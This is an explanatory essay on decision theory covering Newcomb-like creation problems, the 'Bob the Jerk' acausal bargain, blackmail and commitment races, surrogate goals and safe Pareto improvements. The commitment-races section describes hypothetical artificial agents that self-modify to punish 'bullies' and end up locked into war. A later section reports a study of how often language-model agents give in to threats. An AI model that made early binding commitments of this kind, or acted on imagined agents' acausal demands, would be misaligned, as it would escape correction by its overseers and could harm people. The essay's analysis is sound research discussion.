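Whether it is a win depends on how we count people who are never born. Suppose there are 1,000 FDT fathers and 1,000 CDT fathers, each able to have one child, and 99 per cent of each group do as their theory recommends. The FDT fathers have 990 children, who live miserably, and the CDT fathers have 10, who live well. If a miserable life is worth 10 units and a good one 100, the FDT children have 9,900 units in total and the CDT children have 1,000, but the average FDT child has 10 and the average CDT child has 100. A commenter on HonoreDB's post makes the same point about Prometheus, saying that total utilitarians,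 who add up everyone's welfare, want people to take one box, while average utilitarians want them to take both. So comparing how well each group does can't settle the argument until people agree on whether the unborn count as having lost.

### Treutlein's Coin Flip Creation

An evidentialist can make the opposite objection to policy-based theories, that they ignore some correlations they should use. In *Did EDT get it right all along?*, Treutlein (2017) proposes a case in which the creator determines the agent's choice instead of predicting it. Omega tosses a coin before creating the agent. If it lands heads, Omega makes her so that she will take one box in this problem, and puts $1 million in the opaque box. If it lands tails, Omega makes her so that she will take both, and leaves the opaque box empty. Years later she faces the two boxes, without knowing how the coin landed or how Omega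 determined her choice.

An EDT agent takes one box, because that would show that the coin landed heads and the million is there. CDT recommends taking both. So does TDT, because a coin is not a decision procedure and its result doesn't depend on one. But everyone who takes one box gets $1 million, while those who take both get only the small prize.

Treutlein adapted the case from Caspar Oesterheld's "Two-Boxing Gene", in which Omega looks at a gene correlated with two-boxing. Wei Dai had objected that if Omega studied people to learn what the gene indicated, UDT agents could all take one box, and their genes would then always indicate one-boxing. Omega's prediction would in effect depend on their decision procedure. The coin rules this out, and it also blocks the appeal to self-knowledge that some evidentialists make in the smoking lesion problem, because it affects how the agent decides,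 and she may not be able to observe how she decides until she has decided.

A natural objection is that the agent has no choice, since Omega settled her choice when it created her. Treutlein answers that physics settles everyone's choices in advance, including in Newcomb's original problem, and that an agent still has to treat her decision as open until she makes it.

A commenter on the post gave a better objection. Suppose three gurus raise orphans, one teaching CDT, one EDT and one a policy-based theory, and Omega gives each guru one child from a heads toss and one from a tails toss. In each pair, the heads child takes one box and gets the million, and the tails child takes both and doesn't, so the EDT guru's pupils do no better than anyone else's. Treutlein replied that Omega could have allowed for the gurus by making the tails children unable to find the right theory convincing. This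 keeps the correlation, but it also means that no advice could have helped those children. In Newcomb's original problem, by contrast, teaching someone before the prediction to take one box makes her richer, because the predictor takes account of what she has learned.

Treutlein's second version adds a simulation. Omega still uses the coin to decide how to make the agent, but then simulates her choice and fills the box according to the result. He thinks UDT would probably recommend taking one box here, and finds this odd because the correlation between her choice and the money is the same as in the original. A defender of policy-based theories can accept the difference, because the money now depends on what her procedure outputs and not only on the coin. The philosopher William MacAskill thought that FDT would similarly change its recommendation if an agent looked at a lesion and filled the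 boxes accordingly. Heighn replies that it wouldn't, because the agent is only passing on a fact about the lesion.

UDT's recommendation in the original version is less clear. One commenter argued that a selfish UDT agent would take one box after all, because it can prove from the problem description that taking one box implies finding the money. If so, Treutlein's case is no objection to UDT, but explaining why a UDT agent should smoke becomes harder. Treutlein said he was uncertain how UDT works, and his case may mainly show that UDT's defenders need to specify more exactly which connections count.

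### Whether never existing is a loss

Omega creates someone whichever way its coin lands, so Treutlein's case doesn't depend on the value of existing. But Prometheus's creatures and Schwarz's son have to decide how to treat possibilities in which they were never born. A person can be very glad to exist and still give those possibilities no weight, because she knows they didn't happen, so she compares $200 with $100 and takes both boxes.

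She can't reach the same result just by deciding that never existing is no worse than an ordinary life. If L is zero and Prometheus is right 99 per cent of the time, the policy of taking one box is still worth $99 and the policy of taking both is worth $2, because she can have the money only if she exists. To justify taking both, she must either exclude from her calculation the possibilities in which she was never made or think that never existing is about as good as existing with the money.

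A commenter on HonoreDB's post tried to work out which of these UDT permits. He first argued that under UDT an agent should take both boxes, because a person who was never created faces no decision and loses nothing. He contrasted this with counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for money. If it lands heads, the predictor rewards her, provided that she would have paid on tails. The agent exists either way, so if she pays, some possible version of her benefits. He then suspected that he had misunderstood UDT, and that an agent should choose as if Prometheus were watching her decision in order to settle whether to create her elsewhere. This second reading is closer to how policy-based theories handle Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

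*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes "all-upside" from "mixed-upside" cases. In all-upside cases, choosing a policy as if from an earlier point of view gives an agent a higher expected value even at the moment of decision. In mixed-upside cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves that she no longer believes in, and its apparent size depends entirely on her earlier beliefs. Obeying Prometheus appears to be mixed-upside for anyone who is sure she isn't in a simulation, because she gives up $100 and gains only a better chance of an existence she already has. According to the post, a theory can include all-upside updatelessness without the mixed-upside kind, so someone can accept some updateless reasoning and still take both boxes.

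People also disagree about whose loss it would be if the agent had never existed. HonoreDB distinguishes ceasing to exist from never having existed, and says that he and probably most readers think the universe is better for having them in it. One commenter replied that an impartial judge wouldn't care, since someone else would presumably have been alive and happy instead. Such a judge would count the lives Prometheus makes possible, regardless of which blueprints he uses. An agent who cares specifically about herself has more reason to obey, but she can also most easily say that her own existence is already settled.

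A multiverse might change this. If Prometheus acts separately in many branches, the agent's policy affects how many of them contain someone like her, and the people in other branches are real instead of possibilities she has ruled out. Several commenters thought this could justify taking one box. ArisKatsaris disagreed because he doesn't identify with the versions of himself who would obey, so he would gain nothing from their existence and would still have to mutilate himself.

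## Bob the Jerk: two hypothetical agents who would each create the other

In *You're in Newcomb's Box*, Prometheus exists and made the agent, and Omega tells her so. In June 2012, a LessWrong user called Ghatanathoah developed that problem into Creating Bob the Jerk, asking whether an agent could have a similar reason to obey someone who has never existed. The blackmailer in this version, if he is one, appears only in the victim's imagination.

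### How imagining Bob seems to create an obligation

An agent who enjoys her life imagines a man called Bob (not the Bob whose code Alice could read). This Bob is a jerk who would make her life much worse if he existed. If he found that he existed and she didn't, he would create her, provided he predicted that she would create him if their positions were reversed. Omega then leaves her a machine that can make Bob, so she can't refuse on the grounds that nobody knows how, and she has to decide whether to use it.

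CDT gives her no reason to create Bob. She already exists, he doesn't, and creating him can only make her life worse. But a policy-based agent asks what her decision procedure should output for this situation. In some possible worlds, Bob came first, and he creates her only if he predicts that she would use the machine to create him. She exists in her own world either way, but if her procedure outputs "create Bob", she also exists in those worlds. If existing alongside Bob is still worth something to her, she seems to have a reason to create him.

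Bob doesn't exist in her world, so he can't send her a message, and she works out both sides of the bargain by herself. He is even more remote than the distant agent who wanted a monument, because that agent might exist somewhere.

Never thinking of Bob would have left her in the same position as thinking of him and refusing, because he would have predicted that she wouldn't create him. HonoreDB expected readers of *You're in Newcomb's Box* to complain that they would have been better off never thinking about it, and replied that this complaint makes sense only to people who reason causally, who wouldn't be persuaded by the argument anyway. The post had pointed out a beneficial trade to everyone else. The same reply works for Bob. Roko's agent is different, because ignorance of it was supposed to protect people from punishment.

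Refusing Bob also has a smaller downside than disobeying Prometheus. Someone who would refuse Bob still exists in every world where she came first, but someone who would disobey Prometheus hardly ever exists.

### How much of a jerk Bob can be

One commenter tried to work out when the bargain is worth making. He assumed that there are as many worlds where the agent came first as worlds where Bob did, and concluded that she should accept only if Bob takes away less than half the value of her life. The following example, which is not from the post or its comments, extends his calculation to unequal numbers of worlds.

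Let Y be the value of her life without Bob and X the amount by which Bob reduces it. Never existing counts as zero, which is a disputed assumption. In every world considered, one of them comes first and has a machine that can make the other. She comes first in a fraction w of these worlds. Bob predicts her perfectly.

| Her policy | She comes first | Bob comes first | Average over all these worlds |
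|---|---|---|---|
| Create Bob | Y − X | Y − X | Y − X |
| Refuse | Y | 0 | wY |

Creating Bob is the better policy if Y − X is greater than wY, which means that

X < (1 − w)Y.

Suppose her life is worth 100 units and each of them comes first in half the worlds. If Bob would make her life worse by 40 units, the policy of creating him is worth 60 and the policy of refusing is worth 50, so she should create him. If he would make it worse by 60, creating him is worth only 40 and she should refuse. But if she comes first in 90 per cent of the worlds, refusing is worth 90, and she should refuse to create a Bob who would make her life worse by more than 10.

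Bob's mistakes also lower the most she should accept. If he is right only 90 per cent of the time, he sometimes creates her when she would have refused, and sometimes fails to create her when she would have agreed. With w at one half, the most she should accept then falls from 50 units to about 44.

### Once she knows that she came first

The average in the last column gives weight to worlds where Bob came first, but she knows she isn't in one of them. If she uses this knowledge in the ordinary way, w becomes 1 and the condition becomes X < 0. She should then refuse any Bob who makes her life even slightly worse. In the first example, she compares 60 with 100.

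CDT recommends refusing for this reason, and so does a version of TDT that doesn't select policies. EDT usually agrees, since her choice is no longer evidence about who came first. But EDT could recommend creating Bob if she believes that the worlds where he came first are real and she cares about her counterparts there. Using the machine would then be welcome evidence that more of them exist.

UDT recommends creating Bob whenever X is less than (1 − w)Y, even after she has learned that she came first. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an early statement of UDT on LessWrong, explains this by treating possible worlds as programs that may run the agent's decision algorithm. When the algorithm receives an input, it can ignore a world only if that world never gives it this input and nothing there depends on what it would output. Here the input is "I exist, and Bob doesn't". A world where Bob came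 first never gives her this input, but Bob's prediction there depends on what she would do if she received it, so she can't ignore that world.

The post uses the same method for counterfactual mugging, where an agent pays after losing a coin toss because she would have been rewarded had she won. A commenter on the Bob problem turned one into the other. Suppose Prometheus draws up plans for the agent and for Bob and tosses a coin to decide which of them to make. It lands heads, and he makes her. Had it landed tails, he would have made Bob, who would have made her only if he expected her to make him. Bob is now an unnecessary middleman. Prometheus could simply tell her that on tails he would have created her only if he expected her to hand over $100 on heads, and then ask for the money. The commenter could see no reason, apart from a sense of obligation, to treat this differently from an ordinary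 mugging of this kind. (The comment calls it "Pascal's mugging", which is a different problem, apparently by mistake.)

Bob's deal differs from the usual version of counterfactual mugging in a way that may matter. In the usual version, the agent exists before the coin lands, so she could have promised to pay while she still had a chance of winning. The commenter who did the calculation asks whether the agent should have "pre-committed" to Bob's deal, but she already existed by the time she could commit to anything. If she keeps her side of the bargain, she is therefore following a policy she would have chosen from a position she never occupied. It is also unclear what she would have known in that position, and so what value of w she should use.

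Policy-based theories have equally harsh results elsewhere. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* describes a case in which the last person in the universe, who has a happy life, must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box is safe but requires a small fee. The left-hand box contains a live bomb because a predictor, which errs once in a trillion trillion times, predicted that she would take the right-hand one. FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb, since someone who would do so almost never finds a bomb there.

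Defenders of FDT can at least say that its followers almost never die from the bomb. They can't say that losses are similarly rare in Bob's case. If w is one half, then in half the worlds the agent comes first, creates Bob and is worse off than if she had refused. However, she still has a life worth 60 units, while the bomb leaves its victim with nothing.

### Whether Bob is likely enough to matter

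So far, w has been a number someone picked. Several commenters thought a realistic value would be so close to 1 that the agent could ignore Bob.

The most direct version of this argument is that Bob is impossible. One commenter argued that being created by the agent with Omega's help is essential to being Bob, so he can't exist in a world without her and his offer makes no sense. Another replied that if she can roughly simulate Bob in her head, some possible world should contain a more complete version of him. The reply seems right for this purpose. Her procedure's output matters in a world if someone there predicts it, and that person could predict it even if his origin differs from that of the Bob her machine would make.

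A better argument compares how much information it takes to describe each of them. The only Bobs who matter are those who analyse and would create her in particular. Describing such a Bob therefore requires describing her too, but she can be described without mentioning him. The commenter who made this point concluded that Bob was far less likely to exist than he himself was. If he lived in a thousand universes and Bob in one, he would make his life worse in a thousand universes to gain a life in one more. By the condition above, he should then accept Bob only if Bob took away less than about a thousandth of his life's value.

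The argument relies on a way of assigning probabilities known as a complexity prior. The Kolmogorov complexity of a hypothesis is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and a hypothesis of complexity K gets a probability in proportion to 2 to the power of −K. If a world where Bob comes first takes n more bits to specify than a world where she does, hers is 2ⁿ times as likely, and she should accept Bob only if

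X < Y / (2ⁿ + 1).

With a difference of one bit, she should put up with a Bob who lowers the value of her life by up to a third. With a difference of ten bits, the limit falls to about a thousandth.

But she also had to describe Bob to think about him. The first commenter pointed out that if she specifies him completely, her world contains a description of him just as his contains one of her, and the two should be about equally complex. No human could hold such a description in her head, but the machine that makes Bob presumably contains one. A second commenter noted that Bob could also have found a machine for making her, in which case he wouldn't need to contain her description himself. Worlds where she has no machine don't affect which policy is better for her, however many there are, because she exists in them under both.

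If she describes Bob only loosely, any one agent who fits the description may be unlikely, but she has to add up the probabilities of all the worlds in which some such agent came first. The second commenter still doubted that the trade was fair, because Bob's odd response to the problem might make him less likely to have existed. But an agent who uses the machine responds in the same odd way. The argument from complexity is therefore enough to dismiss a Bob who is merely imagined, but it is much weaker once Omega has left a machine.

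### Countless Bobs and an anti-Bob

If the agent owes it to Bob to create him, she may owe the same to everyone else who would have created her on these terms. One commenter worried about having to fill the universe with them. Most would presumably be more pleasant than Bob, so she would have reason to create them first if she could.

She should make only a limited number of bargains, because each one reduces the value of the existence she gains from the others. Suppose there are ten Bobs who don't create one another, and creating each would reduce the value of her life by 9 units. There are eleven equally likely worlds, one in which she comes first and one for each Bob, and she always has access to the machines. If she refuses them all, her average is about 9 units. If she agrees to create all ten, she exists in every world, but her life is worth only 10. She does best by agreeing to create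 five, which gives her an average of 30, although the problem provides no basis for choosing which five.

She can also imagine agents who want the opposite of what Bob wants. The commenter who stressed Bob's complexity described an "Anti-Bob" who would create her only if she *didn't* create Bob, and argued that anyone who takes Bob seriously should take Anti-Bob seriously too. (In another version, Anti-Bob creates her and tortures her for ever if she would create Bob. Punishments without limit raise a separate difficulty.)

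Suppose that she comes first in 50 per cent of worlds, Bob in 30 per cent and Anti-Bob in 20 per cent, and that living with Anti-Bob would not make her life worse. She exists in 80 per cent of these worlds if she would create Bob, always with him, and in 70 per cent if she would refuse, always without him. If a life without Bob is worth 100 units to her, she should create him only if he reduces that value by less than 12.5 units. Without Anti-Bob's worlds, the limit would be 37.5. If Bob and Anti-Bob were equally likely to come first, she should refuse to create any Bob who made her life worse at all.

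Anti-Bob can defeat the argument if he is at least as likely as Bob, but being describable in a single sentence doesn't make him that likely. *Pascal's Mugging*, a LessWrong post about tiny probabilities of enormous rewards, warns that a hypothesis can be far more complex than its English description suggests. Even the commenter who invented Anti-Bob thought him less probable than Bob. Two opposite hypotheses needn't cancel exactly, and someone who assumes they do may just want to avoid an awkward conclusion.

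Bob also has a motive that Anti-Bob lacks. His policy gets him created in worlds where the agent came first, so any selfish agent who reasons by policies might adopt it without our having to stipulate that. Anti-Bob gains nothing by rewarding people who don't create Bob. He needs a special hatred of Bob, and that extra detail makes him less likely. The first commenter added that Bob would face opposite agents too, such as one who would torture him for creating the agent, so the objection applies to both sides of the bargain.

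### Whether Bob would keep his side

Bob's policy gives the agent a reason to create him only if he would really follow it. In a world without her, he is in the same position as she is with her machine. He already exists, and creating her won't cause anything to happen in a world where she came first. If he follows CDT and would rather live without her, he won't create her, so she has no reason to create him.

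Bob must also have thought of the bargain. A commenter on *You're in Newcomb's Box* compares trying to trade with someone who has never heard of such trades to thinking of a wonderful product and finding that nobody sells it because nobody else has had the idea. Bob meets this condition, unlike natural selection, but only because the agent imagined him that way. Alice learned her Bob's policy by reading his code, whereas this agent knows her Bob's policy by definition, so she is uncertain only about how often anyone fits the definition.

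One commenter removed the villainy from the story to show what the two agents have in common. In his version, Bob and the agent merely find each other annoying and smelly. Each would rather live without the other, but would rather live with the other than never exist. The commenter called this "sort of a counterfactual prisoner's dilemma". Creating the other is like cooperating, except that only one of them gets to choose in any given world.

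This symmetry limits how unpleasant the two can be. Creating Bob is the better policy for the agent only if he takes away less than a share 1 − w of her life's value, and creating her is the better policy for Bob only if she takes away less than a share w of his. If he would take away 40 per cent and she would take away 30 per cent, both conditions hold when w is between 0.3 and 0.6. If each would take away more than half, no value of w satisfies both conditions. Whoever is more likely to come first has less reason to create the other, because that person gains fewer extra worlds.

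### Blackmail or a harsh trade

A blackmailer leaves a victim who refuses worse off than if he had done nothing. By this test Bob is offering a trade, though his demand is unpleasant enough to feel like blackmail and he may keep most of the benefit for himself. If Bob came first and did nothing, the agent would never exist, and the same is true if he predicts that she would refuse him. If she came first and refuses, she keeps her whole life and Bob never exists.

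A small change would turn Bob into a blackmailer. Suppose he would create the other agent only if he predicted that she would not create him, and would then make her life so miserable that it was worth −50 units. If w is one half, her life is otherwise worth 100, and Bob's existence would leave her 40 worse off, then creating him is worth 30 on average and refusing is worth 25. This is a real threat, because she would be spared the misery if he did nothing. The usual answer is that once he has predicted a refusal, making a miserable person presumably leaves him worse off and gains him nothing. If he would therefore leave refusers alone, refusing is worth 50.

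That answer doesn't work against the original Bob, because he uses no resources to punish her when he leaves her uncreated, so he has no reason to relent if she is firm. Under a rule of ignoring blackmail and accepting beneficial trades, like the one Yudkowsky proposed in his reply to Roko, she would create Bob whenever X is less than (1 − w)Y.

Someone might object that the default should be a decent creator, since parents who mistreat their child can't excuse themselves by saying that she would otherwise never have been born. This is a fair complaint about how Bob treats the other agent once they both exist, and he may well owe her better. But it doesn't show that he would be threatening her by not creating her, because if he never creates her, there is nobody for him to wrong.

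The answer is less clear if Bob enjoys having her around, as a bully might. He would then want to create her whatever she would do for him, and leaving her uncreated would be a sacrifice he made only to get himself created elsewhere. She still wouldn't exist if he did nothing, so this is still a trade under the original test. But if the default is what he would do if he thought she didn't respond to incentives, he would create her anyway, and his condition becomes a threat to withhold something he wants to give. She could then do better by refusing. If he gave in to a firm refuser, she would have 100 units where she came first and 60 where he did, an average of 80, compared with an average of 60 if she agreed to create him. If he didn't give in, refusing would leave her with an average of 50.

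## The blackmailer who commits before you do

A policy of refusing protects a victim only if the blackmailer's decision to threaten her depends on that policy. Some blackmailers threaten everyone.

In the earlier example of the Countess and the Baron, he demands 10 units of utility from her, and each of them loses 100 if he reveals their affair. Suppose he predicts her perfectly and always carries out his threat if she refuses. He can threaten only people he expects to give in, or he can threaten everyone.

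| The Baron threatens | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| only people he expects to pay | Baron 10, Countess −10 | Baron 0, Countess 0 |
| everyone | Baron 10, Countess −10 | Baron −100, Countess −100 |

If he follows the first rule, she should refuse. If he follows the second, she should pay even under policy-based theories, because he threatens her whatever her policy is.

She may not know which rule he follows. If u is the probability that he threatens everyone, she loses 100u on average by refusing and 10 by paying, so she should pay if u is more than 10 per cent.

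The table also shows that the Baron never does better by threatening everyone if her policy is already fixed. He gets the same from a payer and loses 100 units when he threatens a refuser. He has a reason to threaten everyone only if doing so makes her pay when she would otherwise have refused, or if he can't tell payers from refusers. If he can't tell them apart, he gains on average when more than 10 in 11 people would pay. If he lost 1 unit instead of 100 by revealing the affair, more than 1 in 11 would be enough.

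### The advantage of predicting badly

A mugger in an alley hasn't predicted how his victim reasons about threats, so her policy of refusing can't deter him. It also can't deter a blackmailer who wrongly assumes that everyone thinks as he does and would pay. He threatens refusers too, so a policy-based agent who knows this about him may do better to pay. A blackmailer who predicted accurately would leave her alone if her policy were to refuse, and he would get nothing.

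If half of the Baron's victims refuse, he loses an average of 45 units for each person he threatens. Predicting badly therefore helps him only if most victims pay, and it helps him against policy-based agents only if they know how bad his predictions are.

An accurate blackmailer might decide to become ignorant to gain this advantage. He could destroy his notes on the Countess and write to everyone on a list. But he would do this only if he expected people to pay ignorant blackmailers, so a Countess who would refuse them too gives him no reason to become one. Some defenders of refusal say she should refuse even a stone with a threat carved on it, because someone may have carved it to get her money.

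Whether refusing helps a policy-based agent depends on how the blackmailer became insensitive to refusal. If the Baron has always been obstinate, her refusal prevents nothing. If he made himself obstinate because he foresaw that she would pay obstinate people, a policy of refusing would have stopped him. The probability u should therefore include only blackmailers of the first kind, though she may be unable to tell the two apart. She also needs to exclude people who would cause the harm for their own benefit anyway. For example, a bank repossesses a house after missed payments to recover its money, so a borrower who ignores its letters will lose the house.

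### Coming first without a clock

The Baron's rule works against the Countess if he fixes it first. Between agents who only predict each other, the first is the one that fixes its policy without regard to the other's. "First" can't simply mean earlier in time, since one of them may live in another galaxy or not yet exist.

In Armstrong's version, two programs can read each other's code. The Baron's program moves first if it commits to "threaten everyone" without reading the Countess's, and hers then picks the best reply to his. This holds even if his program is a thousand years newer than hers. The Countess's program moves first if it commits to "refuse" without reading the Baron's, and his reads hers before choosing.

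If each program runs a copy of the other before choosing, that copy has to run a copy of the first, and so on without end. At least one program therefore has to choose without running the other. If both do, the blackmailer may threaten everyone while the target refuses everyone, and they each lose 100 units.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) describes this order as a kind of subjective time. Each agent gradually learns about the other while making its own choices, and in each choice it can respond only to the commitments it already knows about.

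A commitment can't influence someone who never learns of it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel forces the other to swerve, unless he is wearing a blindfold. Avoiding thinking about the blackmailer is the acausal equivalent of a blindfold. But a blindfolded driver can still crash into a car that has no steering wheel. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a more ordinary dispute, in which one side claims resources and the other sees the claim imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. In the model, conflict sometimes occurs even though each side knows exactly what the other wants, and it occurs more often when the claim is harder to see.

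### Commitment races

In Kokotajlo's problem, both sides gain by committing early, so each may commit before it knows enough to do so safely. He applies it to "consequentialists", meaning agents who choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of whether someone's past malice created their options. He calls them bullies because they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in and not retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

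A defensive commitment can also be dangerous. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into war.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are two standard rules for dividing gains. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. They often agree, but not always. Suppose agent A can gain up to 100 units, and agent B gains 100 units minus half of whatever A gains. The Nash solution gives A 100 units and B 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 67. If A follows Nash and B follows Kalai–Smorodinsky,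 each demands what it thinks is fair and sees the other's demand as bullying.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who see this coming may not think for longer. They would all benefit if everyone waited, but each has a reason to commit before the others do, perhaps while it is still foolish. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy but, luckily, couldn't bind herself to do it.

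Policy selection doesn't remove the problem, because an agent that adopts UDT in effect makes many commitments at once. It will act on the policies that looked best early on, whatever it later learns about other agents. If it adopts UDT before learning much about them, it may influence how they behave, but its policies may also rest on bad guesses. Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is big, but he thinks it could be if acausal trade is real.

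### Whether the victim can win by refusing

Derek Parfit described a race of this kind in 1984. Two people share a desert island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One has become a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, and forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. The victim can end her slavery by visibly becoming a "threat-ignorer". Her master would then stop threatening her because he would gain nothing by it.

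Parfit adds that the master foolishly failed to threaten to ignore the victim's change into a threat-ignorer. If he had, the change wouldn't have freed her. He later forgets that she has changed and demands a coconut, she refuses, and he blows them both up. Parfit thinks it was rational for her to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore that threat, which is close to Schwarz's view of the $1 blackmail case.

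In reply to Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky argued that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to someone who seems committed. He illustrated a better response with a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other a share of $10 and both get nothing if the offer is rejected. Suppose the other player threatens to reject anything below $6, and Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair. He would offer $6 with a probability slightly below five in six. The threatener then expects slightly less than the $5 they would have got by asking for a fair share.

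The same method works for blackmail. If the Countess pays the Baron 90 per cent of the time, each threat gains him an average of 9 units from her payments but loses him an average of 10 from revealing the affair when she refuses. That is a net loss of 1 unit, so a Baron who can predict her odds won't threaten her. If he threatens her anyway, she loses an average of 19 units, instead of the 100 she would lose if she always refused.

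| The Countess's policy | Her loss if the Baron threatens only when it profits him | Her loss if he threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|
| always pay | 10 | 10 |
| always refuse | 0 | 100 |
| pay 90 per cent of the time | 0 | 19 |

In this table, mixing is never worse for her than always refusing, and it is better than always paying unless u is above about 53 per cent. It greatly reduces what she loses by refusing, but it works only under two conditions. First, she has to know roughly how much the Baron would lose by carrying out the threat. If he would lose only 1 unit, she can pay no more than 1 time in 11, and if he would lose nothing, she can't pay at all. Second, he must be able to predict the odds but not the result of the random draw, because if he could foresee the result, he would threaten her only when she was going to pay.

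Critics reply that this assumes the other agent will adapt to the victim's policy. A Baron who expected nearly everyone to pay might have fixed his rule before learning about the Countess. He loses by following the rule against her, but he follows it anyway because he adopted it for what he expected to gain across everyone he might meet. He could also commit to punishing people who use Yudkowsky's method, to make them abandon it. Each side is then trying to make the other adapt, and the same argument supports both.

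The first table shows this symmetry. If the Baron threatens everyone and the Countess pays, neither can do better by changing policy alone. The same is true if he threatens only payers and she refuses. Both outcomes are equilibria, and reasoning about best replies doesn't tell the agents which one they are in. Each agent's best policy therefore depends on its prior beliefs about the other. The Countess can safely refuse outright only if she is at least 90 per cent sure that the Baron doesn't threaten everyone. The Baron can profitably threaten everyone only if he is about 91 per cent sure of being paid.

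Refusing blackmail and blackmailing indiscriminately may still differ in practice. A refuser loses nothing when nobody makes a threat, whereas an indiscriminate blackmailer loses something each time it meets a refuser. In a world with many refusers, few agents would gain by blackmailing indiscriminately. But this depends on which agents exist, which decision theory doesn't establish. Wei Dai, who developed UDT, said he had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning into a general theory. Yudkowsky agreed that he couldn't derive a solution from first principles and said he was describing properties a solution should have.

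LessWrong writers have looked for bargaining rules that don't give someone a larger share for being able to hurt the other side. Under one proposal, the ROSE value, giving players buttons that destroy each other's payoffs doesn't change how they divide the payoffs. A reader objected that this also weakens honest sellers. If a baker has already made a loaf and can only hand it over or throw it away, the option to throw it away gives him no leverage, so the customer need pay only a cent. To get more, he would have to agree a price before baking. Some games also have more than one ROSE value, and players might use threats to settle which one to adopt. These rules work only if both sides accept them, or at least if one side applies them and the other responds.

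### Surrogate goals

Another approach tries to make a failed threat less harmful, leaving open who wins. Suppose a rival tells a shopkeeper that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. He has handed the decision to an agent, and he gives it the additional goal of caring as much about the rival burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent gives in, she gets what she wanted, as before. If it refuses, she burns $100 and the shopkeeper loses nothing.

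The additional aim is called a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. Unlike a commitment to refuse, a surrogate goal doesn't make the threatener worse off, so she has no reason to rush to commit before the target adopts it.

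For a surrogate goal to work, the rival has to believe that the agent cares about both outcomes equally. If it cares less about burnt money, she will keep threatening to run the advertisements. Even if it cares equally, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. The shopkeeper could give her one by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat, but this would do harm if she hadn't noticed the surrogate goal. A surrogate goal also won't redirect her if she has already committed to running the advertisements without examining his agent.

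*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can behave this way. It used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and compared how often a model gave in to each. Two methods worked much better than describing the surrogate goal in a prompt. One was fine-tuning, or further training on examples. The other used three separate prompts to make the model detect a money-burning threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat and respond to the rewritten version. The model doesn't see the original threat in the last step, so it can't refuse merely because it knows nobody would be hurt. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

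The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which is much less capable than the models of 2026, and had to adjust their prompts to get useful behaviour. Some models seemed never to give in to threats, which makes a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Others often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and neither worse off. A *safe* one does so no matter how the agents would have played the original game, so they don't have to agree about who would have won.

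*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. The first player can dare or swerve. The second player can dare, swerve or concede, but conceding is always worse for him than swerving, so he would never do it. If he did, the first player would get 8 units and he would get nothing, a larger total than in any other outcome.

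Before playing, they agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and reveal them at the same time. They also bind themselves to play the real game and make payments according to what they wrote.

| What they write | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement | What they actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | hold a lottery: both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
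| first dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | second concedes, first pays him 3 |
| first swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | second concedes, first pays him 5 |
| both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | second concedes, first pays him 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the agreement doesn't change the game's strategic structure. A player who would have dared in ordinary Chicken has the same reason to write "dare" on the paper. Both may still dare, but each would then lose 2 units instead of 9.

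The argument assumes that the players can bind themselves jointly before the game and, in this version, that they can pay each other. It also assumes that they never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The last assumption is the easiest to doubt, because someone who expects an agreement to make the crash less bad might commit to daring more often, which would give the other player a reason not to sign.

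In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) tried the method on randomly generated games and found that allowing payments made safe improvements considerably more common and larger than earlier methods had. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on what they write, an improvement exists in almost every game where one side's gain isn't exactly the other's loss. The paper gives efficient methods for finding improvements in some settings, but in others even deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large games.

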